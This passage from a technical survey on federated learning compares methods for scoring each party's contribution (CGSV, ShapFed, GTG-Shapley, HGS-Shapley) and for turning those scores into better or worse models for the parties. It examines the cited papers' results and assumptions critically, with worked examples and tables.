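The exact figures may overstate the problem. The CELM paper found CGSV much worse than equal weights even when the colour photographs were evenly spread, at 63% against 77%, while Xu and colleagues report that it beat ordinary federated averaging on similar data. The CELM paper measures the joint model, whereas Xu and colleagues measure the models that parties receive, and the two papers may also implement CGSV differently. Other evidence also suggests a problem, though. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, found a rank correlation of only 0.355 between cosine scores and exact Shapley values for 16 parties with colour photographs.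 They print the same figure for 500 parties with handwritten characters, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### Scoring each class separately

ShapFed, which Tastan, Fares and colleagues (2024) present in *Redefining Contributions*, changes which parts of the updates the server compares. The last layer of a classifier has a separate column of parameters for each class, and these determine how strongly the model responds to that class. The server ignores the other layers and computes one cosine per column:

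$$\Gamma_i=\bigl[\cos(\hat w_{i,1},\hat w_{s,1}),\;\dots,\;\cos(\hat w_{i,M},\hat w_{s,M})\bigr],$$

where $\hat w_{i,j}$ is party $i$'s column for class $j$, $\hat w_{s,j}$ is the same column in the aggregate, and $M$ is the number of classes. (This $\Gamma_i$ is a list of scores and has nothing to do with the length $\Gamma$.) The server puts these scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averages them over the classes, and rescales the averages to add up to 1. It then uses them as weights for the next aggregate, again with a moving average.

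The list shows which party has which data. In an experiment with four parties and colour photographs, the first party had all the images of one class, and all four parties shared the other nine classes equally. The other three parties scored lowest on the first party's class, which a single cosine for the whole update would not have shown.

In another experiment, five hospitals had the same number of chest X-rays but different proportions of two classes. The third hospital had a balanced mix, while the first and fifth each had only one class. Shapley values computed from validation accuracy ranked the third hospital highest and the two one-class hospitals lowest. ShapFed's scores showed the same pattern. CGSV scored the fourth hospital far too high and gave the fifth about the same score as the second. Tastan and colleagues attribute this to CGSV's use of all layers, which they consider a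 handicap in large networks.

ShapFed's joint models also performed better than CGSV's. In the experiment where one party had a class to itself, all four parties did worse with CGSV (53% to 57%) than alone (67% to 75%). With ShapFed they reached 69% to 80%. But ordinary federated averaging gave 70% to 76%, and two of the four parties did slightly better with it than with ShapFed.

Averaging over the classes loses much of the information in the separate scores. With ten classes, each counts for a tenth, so a party that is indispensable for one class can gain at most 0.1 from it. The average also gives a high cosine the same weight whether all parties have the class or only one does. CELM avoids the second problem by dividing the evidence for each class among the parties that have it.

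Each column is still compared with the aggregate, and parties with no images of a class also influence that class's column. When a party trains on images of cats, the model learns to respond less to every other class. If four parties have no images of a rare class, all four push its column in roughly the same direction, against the one party that has them. In the four-party experiment, the parties without the class did not outweigh the party that had it, but in a larger group they could.

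ShapFed showed little benefit for rare data in later tests. In the CELM paper's experiment with a Maverick, its accuracy on the rare classes was 82% for the clothing and 38% for the colour photographs, almost the same as with equal weights. The CELM and ShapFed papers share two authors, who had no obvious reason to understate ShapFed's performance. ShapFed did well at spotting free-riders, scoring them below an honest party 97% of the time even with a Maverick in the group.

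The two papers both tested ShapFed's weights on photographs of skin lesions from six clinical centres, but they reported different gains. Tastan and colleagues found that the weights raised balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, by 3 to 8 percentage points at each centre. In the CELM paper, the gain was about 1 point, from 61.3% to 62.3%, while CELM reached 70.2%. The papers used different networks, which may explain part of the difference between the gains.

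### Rewarding breadth, difficulty or an outside direction

Ukaye and colleagues object that similarity scores can penalise updates that are informative but unusual. The two measurements that their Kalman filter combines are ShapFed's scores and a measure of how evenly an update's last layer spreads over the classes. They compute this as an entropy:

$$S=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is roughly the share of the update's squared length that belongs to class $c$. An update spread evenly over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30, and one spread over two has 0.69. The aggregate plays no part in this measure, so it is not circular.

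But entropy helps a party only if its data is varied. A party whose varied data happens to disagree with the majority benefits, while a Maverick that has only its rare class is worse off, because a party with a single class scores close to 0 however rare that class is. Entropy also does little to distinguish parties that have the same classes in different amounts, so Ukaye and colleagues add ShapFed's scores. The paper's main evidence is that the scores correlate with standalone accuracy, which itself undervalues specialists.

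*Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* keeps a separate Shapley value for each class and gives more weight to the classes that the model finds difficult. If $a_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$, the weight is

$$\beta_c=\frac{e^{(1-a_c)/T}}{\sum_k e^{(1-a_k)/T}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 95% on nine classes and 15% on a rare tenth. The rare class has a weight of 0.20 with $T=1$, twice an equal share, and 0.86 with $T=0.2$. How much a Maverick earns therefore depends largely on $T$. The weight falls as the model learns the rare class. The method needs a validation set that includes the rare class, and the paper warns that an attacker could exploit the method by posing as a Maverick.

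*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) changes the reference direction against which updates are compared. The server trains the joint model for a few steps on its own validation data and compares each coalition's update with the resulting change in the model. The parties' weights therefore no longer affect the reference direction.

In the three-party example, suppose the validation data contain both kinds of case equally, so the reference direction is (1, 1), and for simplicity let a coalition's value be its cosine with that direction. The first-round Shapley values are then 0.27 each for parties 1 and 2 and 0.41 for party 3, which now ranks first because no other party can supply what it has. If the validation data contain only the first kind of case, the reference direction is (1, 0) and party 3's value is −0.13.

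## Estimating Shapley values during training

A party's Shapley value depends on how well every coalition's model performs, and in principle each coalition has to train its own. Ten parties can form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, and 20 can form 1,048,576. If one training run takes an hour, running them all in sequence takes about six weeks for ten parties and about 120 years for 20. The parties also have to take part in these runs, because only they hold the data.

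CGSV avoids this computation because it values a coalition by the direction of its update. Other methods still measure accuracy or loss on a validation set, but they train the joint model only once and estimate what each coalition would have achieved.

### Rebuilding models from saved updates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, trace the basic shortcut to a 2019 paper by Song, Tong and Wei. The server saves the updates from ordinary joint training. To estimate how coalition $S$ would have done, it combines only that coalition's updates:

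$$w_S = w_t + \sum_{i\in S}\frac{n_i}{n_S}\,\Delta w_i,$$

where $n_S$ is the number of examples the coalition holds. It then tests the rebuilt model on the validation set and moves on to the next coalition. No party has to train again.

In the earlier example, three parties with 600, 300 and 100 examples together moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.57. The first and third parties had updates of +0.10 and +0.40. Without the second party, they would move the parameter by 6/7 × 0.10 + 1/7 × 0.40, or about 0.14, to 0.64.

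Song and colleagues proposed two versions. In the one-round version, the server waits until training ends and rebuilds each coalition's model once from all the saved updates. In the multi-round version, it rebuilds the models in every round, starting from the current joint model, and adds up the resulting values. With ten parties and 100 rounds, the first version requires 1,024 model tests and the second 102,400. When Liu and colleagues timed the multi-round version on handwritten digits with ten parties, testing took about 98.5% of the time needed to compute the Shapley values.

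A rebuilt model differs from the model the coalition would have trained by itself, because from the second round on, every party starts from a joint model that all of them helped to train. Each party's update therefore depends on the others' data. The Shapley axioms still hold for the rebuilt models, but they no longer guarantee the same things about the parties' data. For example, two parties with identical data may get different values because they go through their examples in different random orders and so send slightly different updates.

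The null-player axiom also doesn't guarantee that a free-rider gets no credit. Suppose a free-rider claims to have 600 examples and sends an update of zero. In a coalition with one honest party that has 600 real examples, averaging in the zero update halves the step. If the honest party's step was too long, the shorter step gives a better model, and the free-rider gets credit for the improvement. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by giving each party the same weight in every coalition it joins, so that a zero update doesn't change the model.

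### Valuing one round at a time

Some servers choose different parties in each round, so they never see everyone's updates at the same stage of training. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, therefore divide up the progress made in each round separately. Let $I_t$ be the $m$ parties that take part in round $t$, and let $v_t(S)$ be the joint model's performance after adding only coalition $S$'s updates. Party $i$ then earns

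$$s_t(i)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S\subseteq I_t\setminus\{i\}}\frac{v_t(S\cup\{i\})-v_t(S)}{\binom{m-1}{|S|}}$$

in that round, and nothing in rounds it sits out. The sum over all rounds is its federated Shapley value.

Wang and colleagues prove that all four axioms hold within a round, and that the parties' totals add up to the final model's performance. But symmetry can fail across rounds. Suppose A and B have the same data, and the server chooses A for the first round and B for the second. If A raises accuracy by 55 percentage points and B by another 5, A's value is 55 and B's is 5, even though choosing them in the opposite order would have produced the same final model.

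Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the federated Shapley value depends on timing, because later updates often change the model less. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) argues that this value may introduce unfairness. The objection seems right for payment whenever the server, rather than the parties themselves, decides who trains in each round. It matters less for a few organisations that take part in every round.

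The weight given to each round affects each party's estimated contribution. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, use weights that fall steadily, so that with ten rounds the first counts fully and the second counts 90% as much. This saves work if the server stops scoring early, but it disadvantages a party whose rare data help only after the model has learned the common cases. They looked for the best round at which to stop scoring and found no general answer.

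### Sampling orders and stopping early

The server can also run fewer tests by sampling. It picks some random orders in which the parties could join, records what each party adds, and averages the results. Take the earlier example in which A and B have the same data, worth 60 points, and C adds 30. If the server samples only the orders A, B, C and A, C, B, it gives A 60 points, B nothing and C 30. The total is still correct, because the gains within any order add up to the full group's value, and a party that never adds anything still gets zero. But symmetry holds only on average over many samples.

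Wang and colleagues calculate how many tests guarantee a given accuracy. If no party can change the model's performance by more than $r$, and the server wants all its estimates to be within $\epsilon$ of the true values with probability $1-\delta$, it needs

$$\frac{2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\,m\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

tests per round. Suppose a party can change accuracy by at most 10 points, and the server accepts errors of up to 1 point with a probability of 95%. Ten parties then need about 12,000 tests, while testing all their coalitions takes only 1,024. With these numbers, sampling becomes cheaper only from 15 parties upwards. The formula covers the worst case, and fewer samples usually suffice, but a handful of companies may as well compute the exact values.

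For large groups, Wang and colleagues also describe group testing, in which the server tests random coalitions and uses the results to work out the differences between parties. The number of tests grows with $(\log m)^2$ instead of $m\log m$. Choosing coalitions at random may still waste effort, since *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that some combinations of datasets affect the final values more than others.

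Liu and colleagues combine sampling with early stopping in their method, GTG-Shapley. The server skips any round in which the joint model hardly improves. In the other rounds, it samples orders in which to add the parties, and stops working through an order once the remaining parties can add little. It chooses the orders so that every party appears early equally often, because the first party in an order nearly always seems to add a lot and the last one little.

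Balancing the early places does not fully restore symmetry. In the example, the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B put each party first exactly once. But A comes before B in two of the three, so A gets 40 points and B gets 20.

Early stopping also violates efficiency, because nobody gets credit for the gains in skipped rounds and orders. These gains are small in total, but the individual contributions may not be. If one hospital's update lowers the loss by 0.01 and another's raises it by the same amount, the joint model does not improve, and the server skips the round without crediting the first or penalising the second.

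### Valuing groups of similar parties

With hundreds of parties, even sampling takes hours. HGS-Shapley, the method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026, reduces the work by first valuing groups of parties and then dividing each group's value among its members. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It compresses every update to 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 for text, by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. With enough numbers, this approximately preserves the distances between updates.
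2. It sorts the $N$ parties into about $\sqrt N$ groups with similar compressed updates, using k-means clustering.
3. It samples 50 random orders of the groups and measures how much the validation loss falls as each group's updates join the rest. The average fall, smoothed over rounds, is the group's value.
4. It computes each party's alignment $s_i = g_i\cdot g_{\text{val}}$, where $g_i$ is the party's gradient and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the validation set.
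5. It divides the group's value among the members with positive alignment, in proportion to $e^{s_i/(\tau\lVert g_{\text{val}}\rVert)}$ with $\tau = 0.05$. The others get nothing. If a whole group has no positive alignment, its value goes to the other groups.

With 100 parties, the server has ten groups to value and needs 500 tests per round. Cheng and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with reference rankings on four datasets:

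| Data | Parties | Rank correlation, HGS-Shapley | Time per round | Rank correlation, GTG-Shapley | Time per round | Time for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 16 | 0.985 | 0.5 s | 0.810 | 12.4 s | 18,500 s |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | 0.965 | 14.2 s | 0.782 | 310.5 s | 19,200 s |
| Handwritten characters | 500 | 0.952 | 7.4 s | 0.795 | 240.2 s | 9,500 s |
| Text from a programming forum | 1,000 | 0.941 | 25.5 s | not reported | not reported | 24,000 s |

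Only the first row uses exact Shapley values. For the larger groups, the slow method sampled 10,000 orderings of the parties. The exact values come from rebuilt models rather than retrained ones, since evaluating 65,536 coalitions took 18,500 seconds. That is about 0.28 seconds each, which is enough to test a model but not to train one. The correlation of 0.985 therefore shows that HGS-Shapley ranks parties almost as the full round-by-round calculation does, but not how well either ranking matches one based on retraining.

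The 0.5 seconds in the first row is hard to explain. Sixteen parties form four groups, which have 15 non-empty coalitions. Testing these coalitions at 0.28 seconds each would alone take about four seconds, unless the two methods ran their tests differently. The times for the larger groups are more plausible.

Cheng and colleagues tested the steps by changing them one at a time on the X-rays. Without compression, the ranking was just as good but took 425 seconds instead of 14. The correlation fell from 0.958 to 0.150 with random groups and to 0.320 with a single group. The method therefore needs good grouping, which depends on the parties having different kinds of data. When all of them had the same mix, the correlation was only 0.450. A poor ranking matters less when the parties are equal, but the exponential in step 5 can exaggerate chance differences. If the validation gradient has length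 1, a difference in alignment of only 0.05 makes one party's share 2.7 times another's. A difference of 0.25 makes it 148 times as large, which leaves the weaker of two group members with less than 1% of the group's value. Cheng and colleagues recommend treating parties equally when their data are too similar to group.

The steep formula is meant to help parties with rare data. In the X-ray experiment, ten of the 100 hospitals each had at least one rare condition that no other hospital had. HGS-Shapley scored such a hospital above an ordinary one 98.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GTG-Shapley. HGS-Shapley did much better than the cosine methods did with Mavericks, but here the server could use a validation set to recognise the rare conditions. If that set held 10% of all the X-rays, as the paper's description suggests, it contained about 22,000 images, 11 times as many as the average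 hospital had for training. A hospital whose rare condition was missing from the set could have earned nothing.

Cheng and colleagues prove that three of the axioms hold exactly or approximately. The values add up to the total, apart from a small error due to grouping. Parties with identical updates get equal values. The symmetry axiom also covers parties that are equally useful in different ways, but their values depend on which group they are in. A party whose alignment is zero or negative gets exactly zero, whereas the ordinary Shapley value can be negative for a party that does harm. The exponential formula violates linearity, which the proof does not cover.

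### Error from the estimator

If a group repeats the whole process, the scores may change because the estimator samples different orders, training involves chance, or the server combines the updates by a different rule. More computation can remove the sampling error. With five parties, for example, the server can test all 31 non-empty coalitions in every round instead of sampling.

Larger groups have to rely on sampling enough orders, and a formal guarantee may be too loose to help. Cheng and colleagues justify their 50 orders with a bound under which about 14 would suffice for 31 groups. But this bound allows an error of 0.05 in each group's value. They assume that all the groups together lower the loss by at most 0.1 in a round, so the average group's value is at most about 0.003. Even with 50 orders, the bound only limits the error to about 0.027, which is still well above that average.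 The evidence that 50 orders are enough therefore comes from the experiments.

Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, study a setting where sampling orders is only one source of error. Each party supplies a random sample of its data, such as 500 patient records from a hospital that has a million. Another sample would give a different Shapley value. They estimate the average value by drawing $G$ fresh sets of samples and trying $K$ orders for each. If $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between data samples and $\sigma_o^2$ the variance between single orders, the variance of this estimate is

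$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\sigma_d^2+\frac{\sigma_o^2}{K}\right).$$

More orders reduce only the second term, while more data samples reduce both.

In one experiment, ten parties held data on wines of different alcohol content and jointly predicted wine quality. In another, they held different sections of an artificial curve. Increasing the data samples from 10 to 200 cut the variance by about 94% for the wines and 95% for the curve. Jia and Pei conclude that data sampling was the main source of uncertainty. But drawing more data samples also means trying more orders, so this test can't separate the effects of the two.

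Changing only the number of orders can separate the sources of variance. Going from 100 to 1,000 orders cut the variance by about 40% for the wines and 90% for the curve. By the formula, the choice of orders caused roughly 40% of the variance for the wines at 100 orders and more than 95% for the curve. At 1,000 orders, it caused about 7% for the wines. The main source of uncertainty therefore differed between the two experiments, and a group would have to run this comparison on its own data before deciding how to allocate its computing time.

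### Chance in the data and in training

Because fresh data may be expensive or unavailable, Jia and Pei also test a version in which each party supplies one pool of records and the server repeatedly draws samples from it. In one of their examples, this cuts the number of records the parties supply from two million to 50,000. When both versions could use only about 2,500 wine records in total, with 1,000 orders per sample, reusing a pool gave estimates with about 90% less variance than using four fresh sets of samples.

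The pool is itself a random selection, and drawing from it again does not correct for an unusual one. With 1,000 orders per sample, going from 50 to 200 samples cut the variance by 73% when the wine data were fresh, but did not reduce it at all when the data came from pools of up to 250 wines per party. A hospital's data in federated learning are usually like a fixed pool. The server can have the hospital train repeatedly on the same 5,000 patients, but this doesn't show what another 5,000 would have contributed.

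Whether that variation is an error depends on what the group is rewarding. If it is paying for the records a hospital actually supplied, it should score an unusually useful set higher. For a long-term contract, it needs the average score over many sets the hospital could supply, and the variance shows how misleading the score from a single set could be.

Contribution scores also vary from run to run, because the starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They had five parties train on small colour photographs and repeated each experiment ten times. They scored the parties with GTG-Shapley and rescaled the scores to add up to 1, so an equal share was 0.20. Under ordinary averaging, a party's score typically varied by 0.02 to 0.06 between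 runs, so a party that scored 0.20 in one run could easily have scored 0.16 or 0.24 in another.

Part of this variation comes from the estimator. The settings allowed GTG-Shapley to use up to 90 of the 120 possible orders and to stop early, although testing all 31 coalitions exactly would have taken little compute. The rest would remain even with exact values, and the group can reduce it only by repeating the training and averaging the scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, it takes about 36 runs to bring two standard errors down to 0.01. The extra runs estimate what a party's data usually contribute, but they do not change what the party contributed to the one model that the group will use.

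### Changing the aggregation rule

The server's aggregation rule, its way of combining the updates, does not have to be a weighted average. Some rules add momentum or adjust the step size. Others, such as Krum, protect against attackers. Krum uses only the update closest to its neighbours.

Geimer and colleagues compared eight rules in more than 20,000 training runs. Three parties trained on each of two sets of colour photographs, and five on each of two sets of greyscale images. In some three-party cases, a party's share under two rules differed by half of the total reward. Even ordinary averaging, which agreed with the other rules more often than most, differed from some of them by up to 30% of the total. These differences also include the effect of chance in training, because they compare separate runs.

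They also compared the scores with each party's share of the data. The scores from every rule except Krum were closer to the data shares than equal payments would have been when the shares were very unequal, but equal payments were closer than any rule's scores when the shares were almost equal. Data share is a rough measure of contribution, though it is more reasonable than usual here because the parties' data differed mainly in amount. A group of similar-sized companies with similar data may therefore do better to skip scoring and divide the reward equally.

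Pejo and colleagues repeated their runs under each rule, so their results show whether a change of rule matters more than chance. They compared ordinary averaging with Krum and three other rules:

- **FedProx** penalises parties for moving far from the joint model.
- **FedNova** corrects for differences in how much local training the parties do.
- **Zeno** keeps only the updates that do best on the server's own data.

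Besides GTG-Shapley, they used a score called ADP, which compares the direction of each party's update with that of the joint update.

Changing the rule had little clear effect on GTG-Shapley scores. In the experiment with the most uneven data, one party had 51% of the examples. Its average score was 0.187 under ordinary averaging, 0.215 under FedProx and 0.207 under FedNova, while single runs under the same rule varied by 0.02 to 0.03. Most of the differences between these rules and ordinary averaging were not statistically significant.

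ADP hardly varied between runs, so the tests could detect tiny changes. In the same experiment, the party's score was 0.556 under all three rules, and no party's score changed by more than 0.001. Pejo and colleagues nevertheless report a typical difference of 0.17 for ADP, which does not match the scores they print. Their conclusion that advanced rules substantially distort scores is too strong for this experiment.

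Another of their experiments supports it better. The five parties had equally varied data, but a growing share of wrong labels. The first party's labels were all correct, and the last party's were completely random:

| Labels replaced at random | ADP, averaging | ADP, Krum | GTG-Shapley, averaging | GTG-Shapley, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.194 |
| 25% | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
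| 50% | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.197 | 0.201 |
| 75% | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.218 | 0.208 |
| 100% | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.189 | 0.203 |

With ordinary averaging, ADP ranked the parties correctly. With Krum, it scored the party with random labels above the one with correct labels, by more than chance would explain. GTG-Shapley's scores did not match label quality under either aggregation rule. They were more stable than ADP's when the rule changed, but in this experiment they contained little information about the parties.

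### Whether averaging over rules finds a true value

FedRandom, the averaging method of Geimer and colleagues, treats each rule's score as a noisy measurement of the same true contribution. Averaging 30 runs that each picked one of five rules at random in every round made the scores far more consistent, but often brought them only slightly closer to the parties' data shares.

Greater consistency does not support the assumption, because mixing the rules would produce it anyway. Suppose one rule always gives a party 40% of the reward and another always gives it 20%. If each run used only one rule, the results would differ widely. If the server instead chose between the rules at random in each of 100 rounds, nearly every run would give the party about 30%, with a typical variation of 1 percentage point. This consistency does not show that 30% is the true contribution, because choosing the first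 rule three times as often as the second would give equally consistent results of about 35%.

The reported errors are also too large and too regular to be noise. In one setting with three parties and small colour photographs, single FedRandom runs varied by 0.005, so the average of 30 independent runs should be accurate to about 0.001. Yet the party with the largest error was on average 0.267 away from its data share. Equal payments would have been much closer, because the parties had nearly equal amounts of data. Either data share is the wrong standard here or all five rules misjudge the parties in similar ways, and more runs would not help in either case.

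The comparison also favours FedRandom. It mixes five rules that Geimer and colleagues chose for their good results in the 2024 study, while the average it is compared with includes all eight, including Krum, which did worst. Some of the improvement may come from leaving Krum out.

FedRandom could still be useful as a compromise. If the parties know which rule favors each of them most, they may never agree on one, but they might accept an average over several rules, even though it gives none of them everything they want. However, FedRandom requires 30 training runs, and the group may end up using a model trained under only one of the rules.

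Different aggregation rules also produce different models, so a party's actual contribution can depend on the rule. If Krum never selects a party's update, that party contributes nothing to the joint model, however good its data are, whereas the same update would have counted under ordinary averaging. More computation can make the estimate under each rule more precise, but it cannot show which rule's scores to use. The parties should therefore choose a rule before training, based on the quality of the model it produces, and calculate the scores under that rule.

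## Turning scores into better or worse models

Once the parties have scores, they have to decide how much worse a low scorer's model should be and how to make it worse. The first schemes hold back part of the updates during training. Later schemes add noise to the training data, give some parties a smaller network, or send them the joint model less often.

### Buying update values with points

FPPDL has no central server, so the parties trade update values with each other for points. Lyu and colleagues give party $i$ a starting balance of

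$$p_i=\lambda_i\,|w|\,(n-1),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is its sharing level, $|w|$ the number of parameters in the model and $n$ the number of parties. In each round, party $i$ tries to spend its whole balance and divides its requests according to credibility. From party $j$ it receives

$$d_i^{\,j}=\min\bigl(c_i^{\,j}\,p_i,\;\lambda_j\,|w|\bigr)$$

values, and pays one point for each. Party $j$ sends the largest values of its update and replaces the rest with zeros. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, records the trades.

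If everyone has the same sharing level, the limit $\lambda_j|w|$ applies once $c_i^{\,j}$ exceeds $1/(n-1)$, the average credibility on the list. So in the first round, every supplier with above-average credibility sells the same amount.

Suppose four parties train a model with 10,000 parameters and all have a sharing level of 0.1. Each starts with 3,000 points and can sell at most 1,000 values to any one buyer. A and D match the majority on 90% of the labels, B on 80% and C on 60%. A's credibility scores for D, B and C are 0.391, 0.348 and 0.261, so it requests 1,174, 1,043 and 783 values, and receives 1,000, 1,000 and 783. If credibility stays the same, the first two rounds go like this:

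| Party | Values received in round 1 | Points after round 1 | Values received in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 2,783 | 3,217 | 2,839 |
| B | 2,750 | 3,173 | 2,793 |
| C | 2,923 | 2,392 | 2,392 |

C has the weakest model but receives the most in the first round, because it starts with as many points as the others and can spend them all on better suppliers. Its low credibility reduces what it receives only after it has sold less than the others. In the second round it receives about 16% fewer values than A.

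A party gains little directly from sharing more unless the others share more too. If A raised its sharing level to 0.5, it would start with 15,000 points, but the other three could still sell it only 3,000 values in total.

Lyu and colleagues report 98.1% accuracy on handwritten digits with 50 parties and different sharing levels, compared with 94.1% for standalone models and 98.6% for a model trained on pooled data. The 98.1% is the best party's accuracy, so it does not show how much the weaker parties lost.

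### Quotas of the aggregate update

In CFFL and RFFL, a server combines the updates and sends each party only part of the result. If the aggregate update has $D$ values and party $j$ has reputation $r_j$, its quota in CFFL is

$$q_j=\frac{r_j}{\max_k r_k}\cdot\frac{n_j}{\max_k n_k}\cdot D.$$

The server keeps the $q_j$ largest values, sets the others to zero, and subtracts a share of the party's own update to avoid double counting. When parties differ in their number of classes, CFFL uses class counts instead of the example counts $n_j$. Xu and Lyu's RFFL leaves out the middle factor, so a party with half the highest reputation receives half the values.

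The middle factor can matter much more than the reputation. In the earlier CFFL example, the fourth party's score was 89% of the first party's. If the fourth party has 300 examples and the first has 1,200, the fourth receives 0.89 × 0.25, or 22% of the values. If it claims to have 1,200, it receives 89%. If it claims 2,400, it still receives 89%, but the first party's quota is halved. These unchecked claims also give the party more weight in the aggregate update. If the factor uses class counts, an honest party with one class out of ten can receive at most a tenth of the values when another party has all ten.

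CFFL is meant to reward strong parties, but even its best party did worse than under ordinary federated averaging. In an experiment with 20 parties and handwritten digits, Lyu and colleagues report accuracies of 93.3% for CFFL's best party, 96.3% for federated averaging and 90.6% for the same party training alone. CFFL therefore gave this party less than half the improvement that federated averaging would have. Part of the loss may come from the upload limit, since the parties sent only the largest 10% of their update values.

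### CGSV's rule and the five-party experiment

CGSV uses similar quotas but adds a setting for generosity towards weak parties, which Xu and colleagues call altruism:

$$q_i=\left\lfloor D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_k\tanh(\beta r_k)}\right\rfloor .$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then levels off at 1. With a very large $\beta$, every positive score falls on the level part, so every party with a positive score receives the full aggregate update. The party with the highest score receives the full update whatever the value of $\beta$.

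Xu and colleagues illustrate the rule with five parties that have 600 images of digits each. Three of them have wrong labels on 20%, 40% and 60% of their images. The table compares the share of values the server withheld, with $\beta=1$, with the share the formula gives for each party's average score:

| Party | Wrong labels | Average score | Withheld in the experiment | Formula, $\beta=1$ | Formula, $\beta=10$ |
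|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% | 41.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% | 73.3% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% | 86.9% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.331 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.342 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |

The figures differ because the server applies the rule each round, while the experiment's scores and percentages are averages over all rounds. Party 5, for instance, must have ranked below another party in some rounds, or it would have received everything.

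Within the range of $\beta$ that Xu and colleagues tested, from 1 to 2, altruism has little effect on these quotas. At $\beta=2$, the formula still withholds 85.6% of the values from party 3. They also give a formula for guaranteeing every party at least a fraction $c$ of the values when no score is below $r$:

$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{2r}\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c}.$$

$\beta$ would have to be about 13 to guarantee party 3 half the values. With more parties, the average score is lower and $\beta$ has to be even higher.

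A party loses less of a single update than the share of withheld values suggests, because the server drops the smallest values first. If the values followed a normal distribution, parties 1, 2 and 3 would still receive about 98%, 81% and 60% of the update's squared length. But the missing changes add up over many rounds, because the server never sends them later. Suppose one parameter in the joint model rises by 0.001 in each of 100 rounds. If that change is always too small to fall within party 3's quota, the parameter ends up 0.1 higher in the joint model and unchanged in party 3's. Among the three parties with wrong labels in the experiment, those with more wrong labels ended up with models that were further from the server's and had higher losses.

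### What the fairness theorem assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a party with a higher score gets a model with a lower training loss. Let $\delta_{i,t}$ be the distance between party $i$'s parameters and the server's after round $t$, and $v_{i,t}$ the update the party receives. If party $i$ scores at least as high as party $k$, and

$$\delta_{k,t-1}-\delta_{i,t-1}\ge 2\,\lVert v_{i,t}\rVert,$$

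then party $i$'s loss after round $t$ is no higher than party $k$'s. The server's model must also be close to a point where the loss is flat, and the loss function must meet some regularity conditions.

The inequality assumes most of what a fairness guarantee should establish. Party $i$ must already be closer to the server's model than party $k$ is, by at least twice the length of the update party $i$ is about to receive. The theorem therefore shows that a party well ahead stays ahead for another round, but not that a higher score puts it ahead. The five-party experiment is better evidence that a higher score has this effect.

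### Adding noise to other parties' data

Quotas control how many values a party receives, which is only loosely related to how good its model becomes. Sim and colleagues start from the value that each party's model should have, measured by information gain, and then train a model with that value. If $\phi_i$ is party $i$'s Shapley value and $\phi^*$ the highest one, its model should be worth

$$R_i=\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v(N).$$

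The parties choose $\rho$ between 0 and 1. At 1, the value of each party's model is proportional to that party's Shapley value, and at 0 all parties with positive Shapley values get the best model.

Strict proportionality can leave a party worse off than if it had stayed out. In Sim and colleagues' example, two parties' data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. The Shapley values are 5 and 3, so with $\rho=1$ the first party gets a model worth 8 and the second gets one worth 3/5 × 8 = 4.8, less than the 5 it could have achieved alone. Setting $\rho$ to 0.92 or lower prevents this, and $\rho=0.5$ gives the second party 6.2. Lowering $\rho$ far enough also ensures that no group of parties could all get better models by leaving together.

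*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* uses the same exponent to ensure that nobody loses by joining. The exponent is needed more here because the values differ more between parties. In the earlier example with only A and C, A's value is four times C's. With $\rho=1$, C would get a model worth 22.5 of the joint model's 90 points, less than the 30 it could get alone, so $\rho$ would have to be at most 0.79. With ordinary Shapley values and $\rho=1$, C would get 45.

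Sim and colleagues' central party trains party $i$'s model on all the data, but adds random noise to the other parties' labels until the information gain equals $R_i$. The model's value ranges from $v(N)$ with no noise down to that of the party's standalone model with unlimited noise, because the party's own labels stay clean. The method therefore could not produce the model worth 4.8 in the example. A party also cannot improve its reward by training on its own data again, because the model already contains everything those data can add.

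### Smaller networks

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *FedSAC*, give each party part of the joint network instead of part of the update. The server sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures how much the loss on a validation set rises. It rescales these rises to add up to 100 and uses them as the neurons' importance scores. Party $i$, with contribution $c_i$, then receives neurons whose scores add up to

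$$100\cdot\frac{e^{\beta c_i}}{\max_k e^{\beta c_k}},$$

starting with the least important. A weak party therefore trains many neurons but lacks the ones that matter most. The server averages each parameter only over the parties that have it.

In FedSAC, a higher $\beta$ is less generous to weaker parties. If two parties' standalone accuracies are 0.40 and 0.30, the weaker party's neurons hold 90% of the total importance with $\beta=1$ and 37% with $\beta=10$. *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift* objects that FedSAC needs these standalone results in advance, which may be unrealistic.

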